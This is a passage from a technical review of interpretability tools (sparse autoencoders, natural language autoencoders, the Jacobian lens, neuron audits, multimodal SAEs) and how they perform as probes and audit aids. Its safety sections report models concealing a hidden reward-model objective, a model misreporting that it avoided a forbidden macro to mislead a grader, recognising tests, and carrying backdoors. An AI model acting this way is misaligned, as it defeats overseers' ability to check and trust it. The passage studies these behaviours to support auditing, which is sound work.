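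The latents' labels did help the researchers see what some SAE probes had learned. One probe was meant to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight latents was labelled as responding to scientific equipment. A language model ranked the eight latents by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the most relevant one raised the probe's score on the changed texts by 0.024, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The same procedure raised the score by 0.052 on another task, but a third task seemed to need all eight latents.

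*Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how the researchers were repeatedly misled by promising results that vanished when they found a stronger baseline. For example, an SAE probe that takes each latent's highest value across the text can beat an ordinary probe that sees only the last token, but it did not consistently beat a probe with its own attention mechanism, which can also draw on every token.

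### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to real safety monitoring. They tried to use activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful user requests. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing. They also turned some harmful-looking prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The prompts, jailbreaks and harmless tasks in the final test came from different sources than those in the training set.

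An ordinary linear probe ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one more than 99.9 per cent of the time, even in the final test. No single latent could fit even the training set. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse in the final test. The group had predicted that a few meaningful latents would generalise better than a probe that could use the whole activation. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

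Part of the problem was that the SAE had discarded information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions scored only 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower in the final test. There, it ranked about 1 pair in 20 wrongly, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 for the probe trained on the original activations. A monitor that used the reconstructions would therefore have looked reliable during development but become less accurate when users wrote unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

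The results do not show whether the SAE missed a feature for harmful intent or the model has no such feature. "Harmful" may be a mixture of many concepts, and that mixture depends partly on who labelled the data. A linear probe can add up thousands of small contributions, but a probe with 20 latents cannot. If the model has no feature for harmful intent, the SAE could describe the model correctly and still make a poor monitor.

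Besides this experiment, Smith and colleagues cited negative results from other groups as reasons for stopping, including AxBench's finding that prompting steers models better than SAE latents do, a study in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing knowledge of biological weapons, and the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. They concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and moved on to other work, such as comparing models before and after training. By December 2025, the team was calling its approach "pragmatic interpretability". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on problems that matter for making AI go well, and to measure its progress on them.

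### Finding problems nobody has labelled

In the same project, an SAE helped the researchers discover a flaw in their data. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, and one of the latents that best separated them responded to question marks. The researchers then noticed that only the harmless collection contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training any of the probes they reported, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They might have found the problem without an SAE, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by running an ordinary probe over general text and reading the passages it scored highest.

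In 2025, Kenny Peng and others argued that SAEs are good at revealing unknown concepts but less good at acting on known ones, and that this difference explains most of the conflicting evidence. Researchers have to specify a property before they can train a probe for it, but they can use an SAE to find candidate concepts they hadn't thought to look for. Once they have found a candidate, they can use an ordinary probe to detect it.

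OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment, also from 2025, is a good example of discovery. A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can begin to behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared the activity of SAE latents before and after such training and found several that seemed to represent misaligned characters, or "personas". A latent for a toxic persona had the most control over the behaviour, and its activity helped predict which models would become misaligned. The label suggests that the model has learned to play a kind of character, an explanation that researchers might not have tested otherwise.

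A more direct test of discovery is to hide a fault in a model and ask people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this by training a model to please reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The training data included invented research describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The model learned to act on most of them and to conceal why. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth could only send prompts to the model.

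Teams with SAEs have found a model's hidden objective, but they may not have needed the SAEs. The successful teams also had the training data, which contained documents that spelled out the biases, and searching those documents by meaning was a good baseline. In later experiments with automated auditors, an SAE helped only if its own training text included the invented research. The SAE may therefore have been mainly a complicated way to search for documents that described the biases.

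### Turning activations into text

Instead of a numbered list of latents, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation *h* and writes a text *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the squared error

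‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. This is the same goal as an SAE's, with a passage of text in place of the sparse latents. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, because it gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a better reconstruction.

The goal does not require the text to make sense, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To start them off with readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude guessed what a model would be thinking about at that point. Explained variance rose from 30–40 per cent at the start to 60–80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered it only slightly, which suggests the information was in their meaning rather than in a code.

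The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included a source that the passage did not mention. Broad themes were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they have no similar check for claims about what the model was computing, which interest them most.

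*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reconstruct activations well while making implausible statements. Its experiments changed the guesses used to start training an NLA for Qwen2.5 7B. The NLA had some resistance to irrelevant statements in the guesses. But when all the guesses were implausible, it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, even though 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. SAEs had a similar problem on artificial data, where dictionaries that recovered very different numbers of true features explained the same share of the variance.

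### How auditors use these tools before a release

Anthropic has used NLAs in safety audits of new models, usually to suggest explanations that researchers then check with other methods. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the model answered, and before anything in the prompt suggested Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an answer in the original language, and they later found such examples.

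In another case from the same audit, researchers used attribution graphs as the check. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. In the attribution graph, a latent for numbers ending in 91, which came from the model's own calculation, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, which came from the tool's result. This supports a more innocent explanation than a plan to deceive the user, although the NLA's descriptions did mention deception at the token where the model gave its answer.

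The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes a less innocent case from training. The model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the NLA did, and it described the line as a way to mislead the grader.

Auditors also want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of this on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions during coding, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. In the destructive-action tests, the model's output never mentioned suspecting a test. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered the model towards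 or away from representing a test, the measured awareness rose or fell as expected. More realistic prompts also tended to lower it.

These percentages are more useful for comparing tests than for estimating how often the model thinks it is being tested. The researchers took descriptions at 50 tokens of each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any one of them qualified. One qualifying description was "Consistent with swebench task format", which could mean only that the text resembled a benchmark. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected suspicion of a test less often than the model openly stated it, probably because few of the 50 tokens were near those statements.

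### Repeating the hidden-objective audit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the reward-model objective. This time they trained both the NLA and the SAE on general text, without the invented research. The auditor was an AI agent that could question the model and use different combinations of tools. To win, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting biases in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with the NLA won 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without it won less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

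The SAE did not reliably improve results in any version of the test. It had latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but agents did not find a latent for the idea connecting those habits. The NLA did help agents explain the habits they had seen, but it did not help them find significantly more.

The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because its two halves started as copies of the model under audit and so already contained that model's knowledge of the invented research. An auditor of a real model could also start from copies, so the comparison is a fair test of the tools. But it is partly a test of whether a model can be trained to describe its own hidden knowledge, and another model might have hidden knowledge that its copy cannot put into words. The layer also mattered, as an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular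 biases but never reward models. When agents could search only the documents from the first stage of training, ordinary search did well and the NLA added nothing.

NLAs need too much compute for some uses. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and each description takes hundreds of tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs and linear probes take much less compute to run, so they remain better candidates for continuous monitoring. Small NLAs may also be less capable. Neuronpedia found one for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters workable for simple concepts, but could not use it to show the model planning a rhyme, as researchers had done with the NLA for Opus 4.6.

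### Reading the words a model is ready to use

The Jacobian lens, from July 2026, also turns activations into words but needs no second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, begin by measuring how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 passages:

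*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Here *h*_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ and *h*_final is the activation at the final layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by *J*_ℓ and apply the model's usual final step. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later.

The average matters because a direction can promote a word in one context for reasons specific to that context. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one passage and by 0 in two others, while a push along another direction raises it by 2 in all three. The first direction averages 1 and the second averages 2, so the lens ranks the second higher, and that direction has the more general link to the word. When a Qwen model was asked how many legs an animal that spins webs has, Neuronpedia's version of the lens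 showed "spiders" as the top word inside the model, which then answered correctly without writing out any reasoning.

In safety tests, the lens revealed words that did not appear in the models' answers. It showed "reward" and "bias" in the model with the reward-model objective, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. In some tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding directions could make the model behave harmfully when it otherwise had not. This result is hard to interpret because removing those directions also makes the model less likely to write that the situation looks fake, and writing this could itself change what the model does next.

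A word such as "trick" is a lead, and someone still has to find out what it refers to. Each of the lens's directions stands for a single token, so it has no direction for a concept that takes several words. Its output is also mostly noise in the first third of a model's layers. In an informal test on Qwen2.5 7B, a detector built on the lens scored 0.746 at finding cases where the model had silently followed a hint. A method based only on word counts scored 0.690, and the gap was too small to meet the standard the tester had set in advance. As with NLAs, there is more evidence that the lens is useful as a source of ideas than as a detector.

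However, it takes much less compute than an NLA. Once someone has calculated *J*_ℓ for a model, each reading takes little more than a matrix multiplication. Neuronpedia offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

### Neurons as safety tools

If neurons are as interpretable as some researchers now believe, auditors could skip the learned dictionary. Shone and Dunlap tested this in open models. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons for each task based on the passages that activated them, automated descriptions of them, and the words the Jacobian lens gave for their output vectors. Neither method required labelled examples or further training.

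The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons therefore seem to have the same weakness as SAE latents when labels are available. They may be most useful for detecting a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples of it. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering as trained methods did.

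Neurons have another advantage for auditing what fine-tuning has changed, because the model keeps the same neurons and an auditor can compare each one with its earlier version. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with emergent misalignment and models with backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. They also studied subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and some of their methods needed only the model's weights. That could help with backdoors, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour.

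They also examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the removal methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing a model only by asking it questions could miss the difference, because the model gives wrong answers in either case.

### Does a useful feature have to be real?

A monitor must be accurate on the inputs it will receive, whether or not it relies on a natural unit of the model. The linear probe for harmful intent may combine thousands of unrelated directions, yet it worked on new jailbreaks. The question-mark latent may well match a real feature of the model, but it would have failed to detect harm when a user phrased a harmful request as a question. Researchers can measure a monitor's accuracy directly by testing it on new kinds of prompt.

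Leads for an auditor can be even less reliable, as long as they don't take too long to check. If one description in five points to a real problem and each takes an hour to check, an auditor will find a problem about every five hours. The training examples behind the Russian answers are evidence whether or not the NLA described the model's activations accurately. Many latents that don't reappear in a second training run could also be useful as leads.

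However, to claim that a model has no dangerous goal, researchers need to know what their tools would have missed. In the repeated audit, someone who checked the SAE's dictionary for dangerous goals might have found the chocolate latent, which looks harmless, and passed a model that was deliberately exploiting its training. A complete inventory would prevent this, but current dictionaries leave part of every activation in the error term, and a second run produces meaningful latents that the first one lacked.

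A failed search is also weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose an auditor puts the chance that a model has a hidden objective at 10 per cent, and uses a method that finds such objectives 15 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. An audit that finds nothing lowers the chance only to 8.6 per cent. Twenty independent audits would find an existing objective about 96 per cent of the time, but audits with the same tool are not independent. If the tool is applied to the wrong layer, or the model represents its objective in a form the tool cannot express, all twenty can fail for the same reason.

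## Do the methods work on image and multimodal models?

The first circuits came from an image classifier, but most SAE research has used language models. Researchers have since trained SAEs on models that encode images, match them with captions, answer questions about them or generate them from text. The training procedure hardly changes, but it is harder to label the latents and check the labels.

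### From words to patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes these vectors much as a language model processes tokens. A 336-by-336-pixel image cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576. Many vision transformers add an extra token that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. An SAE can decompose the vectors for the patches, the extra token or both.

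Image patches correspond to concepts less closely than words do. "Dog" is usually one token, but a dog in a photograph may cover a hundred patches, some of which include both the dog and the background.

Image encoders such as DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images, also have no vocabulary, so researchers cannot list the words that a latent's direction promotes, as they can in a language model. OpenAI's CLIP offers a partial substitute by pairing an image encoder with a text encoder. The two are trained together so that an image and its caption receive similar embeddings, which lets researchers measure how close an image's embedding is to that of any word.

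*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) presents GRACE, a method that uses this link to rebuild image embeddings from a fixed list of words, so every unit has a label from the start. Image and text embeddings have different geometries, so a sum of word vectors cannot reproduce an image embedding exactly. GRACE is instead designed to preserve how similar the images are to one another. It cannot reveal a concept that is missing from its list, whereas an SAE might.

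Researchers usually label SAE latents from example images. A vision-language model is given the five images that most activate a latent, with the inactive patches blacked out, and describes what they share. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, argue that this masking removes too much context. They also gave the labelling model the question and answer that came with each image. When they tested the labels with CLIP, a latent's own label was among the five that best matched its images in 79 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent for the earlier method.

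However, the new method proposed labels for only 602 latents, compared with 1,391 for the earlier one. If the percentages apply to all of these labels, the number that passed rose only from about 430 to about 480. A label can also reach the top five more easily when there are fewer labels.

Looking only at the patches where a latent is active can hide what the latent is for. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes latents in DINOv2 that are active everywhere in an image except on a particular object. A classifier trained on DINOv2's activations uses these latents to recognise the object. Someone who saw only the active patches would probably label such a latent "background".

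Position is another source of mistakes. Vision transformers give each patch information about its location, so a latent can depend on where a patch is instead of what it shows. A latent that is active along the bottom edge of every image might be labelled "ground", because those patches show grass, floor or road in most photographs. Turning the images upside down would expose the error. In DINOv2's later layers, information about position occupies only about two dimensions, which makes it easier to subtract before repeating an analysis.

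### Where the autoencoder goes

A typical vision-language model that answers questions about images has three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the image patches into vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts these vectors into a form the language model can take as input. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question.

Researchers can train an SAE on the image encoder, which processes only images, or on the language model, where one dictionary has to represent both image patches and words. With CLIP, they can also train an SAE on the final embeddings of images and captions.

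### A score for single meanings

Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a monosemanticity score that does not require labels. They record a latent's value on a large set of images and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1. A separate image encoder, usually DINOv2, measures the similarity of every pair of images. The score is the average similarity, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the latent:

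score = Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ*s*ₙₘ / Σ *a*ₙ*a*ₘ

Here *a*ₙ is the latent's rescaled value on image *n*, *s*ₙₘ is the cosine similarity of images *n* and *m*, and the sums run over all pairs of different images. (The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead. Latents that are inactive on most images would then score close to 0, which does not fit the reported scores of up to 1.)

Suppose a latent has values of 1 and 0.8 on two koalas and 0.1 on a ruler. The koalas have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0 to the ruler. The three pairs have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.72/0.98, or about 0.73. If the latent had a value of 1 on all three images, the score would be 0.3.

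The score agrees reasonably well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people two grids of 16 images, each containing the images that most activated one unit, and asked which grid was more focused on a single thing. Across 1,000 questions, people chose the unit with the higher score in 79 per cent of cases. Agreement was only 56 per cent when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, but above 90 per cent when the scores were far apart.

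The researchers compared SAE latents with what they call CLIP's neurons, which are entries of the residual stream or the final embedding, not neurons in the MLP blocks. The residual stream and final embedding have no privileged basis. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether MLP neurons are usable units, or about the retrained InceptionV1, in which nearly all last-layer neurons were interpretable.

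The best raw entry scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the SAE had as many latents as entries, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. Average scores were much lower, roughly 0.04 in layer 11 and 0.2 in layer 22. Larger dictionaries did not reliably raise the average. For the final embedding, the average fell from 0.19 to 0.13 when a BatchTopK dictionary grew from 4 to 64 times the number of entries. A perfect score somewhere in a huge dictionary is not very impressive, because a latent that is active on only two nearly identical images would score close to 1.

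The scoring method also puts raw entries at a disadvantage. Suppose an entry is 1 on koalas, −1 on a few other images and 0 on everything else. Rescaling turns the zeros into 0.5. If one image in 1,000 shows a koala, pairs of unrelated images then get nearly all the weight. The entry would score about 0.01, close to the average similarity of two random images, even though its strongest activations were all on koalas. This probably happened in CLIP, because the raw entries' scores were almost identical, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004.

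Pach and colleagues tested whether latents in the image encoder affect a complete vision-language model by attaching an SAE to the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA 1.5. They set one latent to a high value on every image patch and left the connector and language model unchanged. When they gave the model a blank white image and asked for a love poem, the poem's subject shifted to pencils as they raised the value of a "pencil" latent.

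They also repeated a simpler test with 1,000 latents, asking LLaVA to say in one word what the white image showed. The average CLIP similarity between this word and the latent's top images rose from 0.212 without steering to 0.259 with it. The average similarity between the name of an ImageNet class and a picture of that class is 0.283, so steering closed about two-thirds of the gap. A direction found in the image encoder can therefore still control the answer after passing through the connector. But they compared steering only with no steering, so the result does not show that SAE latents work better than simpler directions, such as the difference of means that beat them in AxBench.

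The evidence on classification has a similar gap. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) describes classifiers that use SAE latents from image encoders, trained on ordinary ImageNet images and tested on sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. It reports that the latents generalise to these images. In language models, ordinary probes often generalised better than SAE probes, so the important comparison is with a classifier that uses the whole activation.

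### Random dictionaries and repeated runs

Korznikov and colleagues included a small test on CLIP in their study of random baselines. They compared existing SAEs for four layers with SAEs of the same design but with random weights. For rarely active latents, they looked at images with high, medium and low activations. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The researchers judged the images by eye, so the test doesn't measure the size of the difference.

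CLIP kept its trained weights in this test, so the test doesn't show what an SAE would find in an untrained image model. Heap and colleagues showed why that matters for language models. An untrained vision transformer would still give similar-looking patches similar activations, so an SAE might learn a latent for patches of blue sky. The images that activated it would look alike, and the latent could get a good monosemanticity score. Training SAEs on an untrained CLIP and scoring them would show how much of the score depends on what CLIP has learned.

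The evidence on stability is better. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of dictionary on image models four times each, changing only the random seed. They paired latents from different runs with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the cosine similarity of the paired directions. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, the average was 0.54. The researchers interpret a value of about 0.5 as meaning that roughly half of the concepts reappear and the other half are new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every latent had a partner with exactly that similarity, so it cannot be compared directly with the percentages for language models, which count pairs above 0.7.

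As in GPT-2, a ReLU SAE was more stable than a TopK SAE but less accurate. Its average similarity was 0.71, and it explained 84 per cent of the variance, compared with 90 per cent for TopK.

To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues require each direction to be close to a weighted average of real activations:

*D* = *WC* + Λ

Each row of *C* is a typical activation, found by sorting the training data into 32,000 clusters and taking their centres. The weights in each row of *W* are never negative and add up to 1. Λ is a correction of limited size. On DINOv2, these "relaxed archetypal" SAEs had an average similarity of 0.93 between runs and explained 89 per cent of the variance, about as much as TopK SAEs.

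Some of this stability may come from how the dictionaries are initialised. In the code that Fel and colleagues print, each row of *W* starts with all its weight on one cluster centre, and Λ starts at 0. If all four runs used the same centres, their dictionaries started out identical regardless of the seed. Their agreement would show that the constraint keeps the directions from drifting apart, which is weaker evidence that the model determines those directions. Finding new cluster centres in a different set of images for each run would be a stricter test.

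Fel and colleagues also tested whether the directions were correct by comparing them with those in an image classifier's last layer, which has one direction for each class. A good dictionary might be expected to contain similar directions. For a vision transformer and dictionaries of 32,000 latents, the average similarity between a class direction and the closest latent was 0.50 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.29 for a TopK SAE. The test may favour the archetypal design, since the average of activations from one class often points roughly in that class's direction.

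In another test, they made collages of four objects drawn from a set of 9 to 20 and trained SAEs with one latent per object. On DINOv2, the best latent for each object detected the object's presence or absence with 94 per cent accuracy in the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81 per cent in the TopK SAE. If each collage contains four different objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the set, so the TopK result is weaker than it looks.

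### Directions or regions

*Into the Rabbit Hull* applies an archetypal dictionary of 32,000 latents to DINOv2 and questions whether the concepts it finds should be described as directions. It proposes that the model builds a patch's activation by adding several mixtures, each with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For example, a patch's activation might be the sum of a mixture of animals close to "rabbit", a mixture of colours close to "brown" and a mixture of textures close to "fluffy". Under this proposal, a concept is a bounded region around a typical example.

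This differs from the linear representation hypothesis in what it predicts about steering. Under that hypothesis, "rabbit" is a direction, and an activation can move along it without limit, representing the concept more and more strongly. But if "rabbit" is one corner of a region, its weight cannot exceed 1, and pushing harder moves the activation outside the range the model uses.

The proposal fits how attention works, because each head produces a weighted average with weights that add up to 1, and the heads' outputs add together. However, MLP blocks also write to the residual stream, and their outputs need not be weighted averages.

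The other evidence is suggestive. The dictionary's directions were more alike than the nearly perpendicular directions that superposition would favour, but the archetypal method could explain some of that similarity. In the earlier comparison on DINOv2, the most similar pair of directions had a similarity of 0.97 in the relaxed archetypal dictionary and 0.73 in the TopK dictionary. The activations of patches from a single image also formed a connected, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed information about position. But neighbouring patches usually look alike, which could produce a connected set without any mixtures.

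### One concept, two latents

An SAE trained on both images and text often learns one latent for pictures of dogs and another for the word "dog". *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) calls a dictionary "modality-split" if an image and its caption never activate the same latent. (A modality is a kind of input, such as images or text.) Such a split is surprising in CLIP, which is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings.

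In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that the split reflects a real difference inside the model. They trained separate SAEs on image embeddings and text embeddings. For 65 kinds of object, they found the latent in each SAE that best indicated the object and compared the two latents' directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.49, an angle of about 60 degrees. Two SAEs can disagree even when they describe the same data, so the researchers also compared independent SAEs within one modality and found that their directions were closer together.

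An angle of 60 degrees between the two directions is enough that an SAE with enough latents will tend to use a separate one for each. A single latent halfway between them would be 30 degrees from each and leave a quarter of each direction's squared length unexplained. Two latents can reconstruct both directions exactly, with only one active at a time.

Kaushik and colleagues add a penalty that makes sharing cheaper. If *z* and *w* are the lists of latent values for an image and its caption, the penalty is

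√(*z*₁² + *w*₁²) + √(*z*₂² + *w*₂²) + …

If the image gives one latent a value of 1 and the caption gives a different latent a value of 1, the penalty is 2. If both give the same latent a value of 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. The researchers also mask latents at random during training to encourage sharing. They report more shared latents and fewer dead ones than with standard SAEs on both CLIP and CLAP, a similar model for sound and text.

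They also prove that any split dictionary can be turned into one in which every image shares a latent with its caption, while adding at most one active latent per input. But the new dictionary needs an extra direction for every image–caption pair in the data, so the theorem does not show that the model has general concepts shared by images and text.

Lee and colleagues warn that forcing the latents together makes the reconstruction worse, because one direction has to represent two. They keep the two SAEs separate and, after training, match latents that tend to be active on an image and its caption. They report that this improves reconstruction and searching for images with text. If CLIP has two directions for "dog", a split dictionary describes it more accurately, and the matching shows that the two belong together.

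### Measuring agreement between images and text

Kaushik and colleagues adapted the monosemanticity score to two modalities. For each latent, they pair every image that activates it with every text that activates it. A separate model that embeds both images and text measures the similarity of each pair. The score is the average similarity, weighted by the latent's activation values. A latent scores 0 unless it activates on both images and text.

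*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, November 2026) used this score to compare four designs inside complete vision-language models. VL-SAE first aligns image and text representations by training on matching pairs. MA-SAE, the paper's own design, has separate groups of latents for images, for text and for both.

| Design | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 13B | InternVL3 8B |
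|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.184 |
| VL-SAE | 0.160 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Group-sparse SAE | 0.172 | 0.173 | 0.182 |
| MA-SAE, shared latents only | 0.239 | 0.241 | 0.239 |

The group-sparse penalty helped slightly in the LLaVA models and not at all in InternVL3. MA-SAE did best, but its score covers only the latents meant for both modalities. Liang and colleagues report that MA-SAE also did best when the designs had matched budgets.

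Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, tried to improve agreement by working on the images alone. In a standard SAE for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a latent for a park bench might also be active on scattered patches of grass. Their structured SAE first groups patches that are close together and attend to one another. It then encourages patches in the same group to share latents and patches in different groups to use different ones.

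They measured the overlap between a region and the patches that activate its best-matching latent, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. In layer 15, the average overlap rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the training rewards latents for covering whole regions. The share of latents with matching image and text explanations also rose by 4.3 per cent in layer 5, although the new penalties apply only to image patches.

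Shared latents may still be a small minority. Among the first 5,000 latents of an SAE for LLaVA-NeXT 8B, Lanza and colleagues classed 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal. A latent counted as multimodal if its image and text labels had a similarity above 0.8. The count depends heavily on this threshold, rising to 223 at 0.7 and falling to 23 at 0.9.

### Using latents to reduce hallucinations

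Vision-language models often describe objects that are not in the image. Developers can reduce these hallucinations with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. A language model often chooses the preferred answer, but the style of the answers can affect its choice. When Liang and colleagues added phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 answers without changing what they claimed about the image, the average scores from three language-model judges rose by about 8 per cent.

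A grounding score based on MA-SAE's shared latents replaced the judge. The score is the fraction of the answer's active shared latents that the image also activates. If an answer activates ten shared latents and the image activates eight of them, the score is 0.8. The higher-scoring answer in each pair becomes the preferred one.

They compared this with four other ways to choose the preferred answer: ratings from GPT-4V, CLIP similarity between image and answer, a method based on a standard SAE (SAE-V), and a mix of CLIP scores and model probabilities (DA-DPO). The table shows the percentage of answers on the Object HalBench benchmark that mention an object not in the image. It also shows coverage on the AMBER benchmark, which is the percentage of objects in the image that the answers mention.

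| How answers were chosen | LLaVA 1.5 7B: invented objects | LLaVA 1.5 7B: coverage | InternVL3 8B: invented objects | InternVL3 8B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52.7 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4V ratings | 43.7 | 54.3 | 30.3 | 71.2 |
| CLIP similarity | 42.3 | 55.3 | 26.7 | 72.3 |
| SAE-V | 59.3 | 54.1 | 28.7 | 70.2 |
| DA-DPO | 51.3 | 53.5 | 30.3 | 71.1 |
| MA-SAE | 18.7 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 72.5 |

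The reduction for LLaVA is large, but the model also mentioned fewer of the objects that were in the image. One reason may be that the score tends to favour short answers, since a longer answer activates more latents and is more likely to activate one that the image does not. Liang and colleagues found that MA-SAE kept its advantage when they controlled for length and when they compared models at equal coverage.

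The lower coverage also disappeared when the training pairs were LLaVA's own answers instead of answers from 12 other models. The rate of invented objects was then 23.0 per cent with MA-SAE and 42.3 per cent with a language-model judge, with coverage of about 51 per cent for both. This is one of the stronger practical results for SAEs because it includes four competing methods. However, none of them was a probe trained on labelled examples of real and invented objects, a kind of baseline that has often matched SAEs on text. The researchers also trained only one MA-SAE for each model, so the results do not show whether a second run would produce the same shared latents.

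*SAVERA* (Shen, Shi and colleagues, November 2026) used a sparse code to connect DINOv2 to the language model Vicuna without retraining either. Of its captions for 5,000 images, 9.1 per cent contained an invented object, compared with 11.3 per cent for the best of the other connectors. SAVERA also adds several attention and gating steps, and the other connectors were ordinary ones without sparse codes, so the comparison cannot show how much the sparse code contributed.

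### Circuits beyond text

Tracing circuits of latents in a vision transformer requires dictionaries at many depths. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes TopK SAEs for the residual stream at every layer. Researchers have studied vision-language models by patching activations and ablating attention heads. Liao and colleagues point out that most of this work studies whole components, such as heads and layers, which can each have several meanings.

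The closest equivalent to an attribution graph comes from image generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a text prompt, until an image remains. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for the MLP blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell], a diffusion transformer that processes text and image tokens in parallel streams. Each transcoder also receives the current step as an input, because a block's behaviour changes as the noise disappears. The researchers then built graphs from these transcoders, much as is done for language models.

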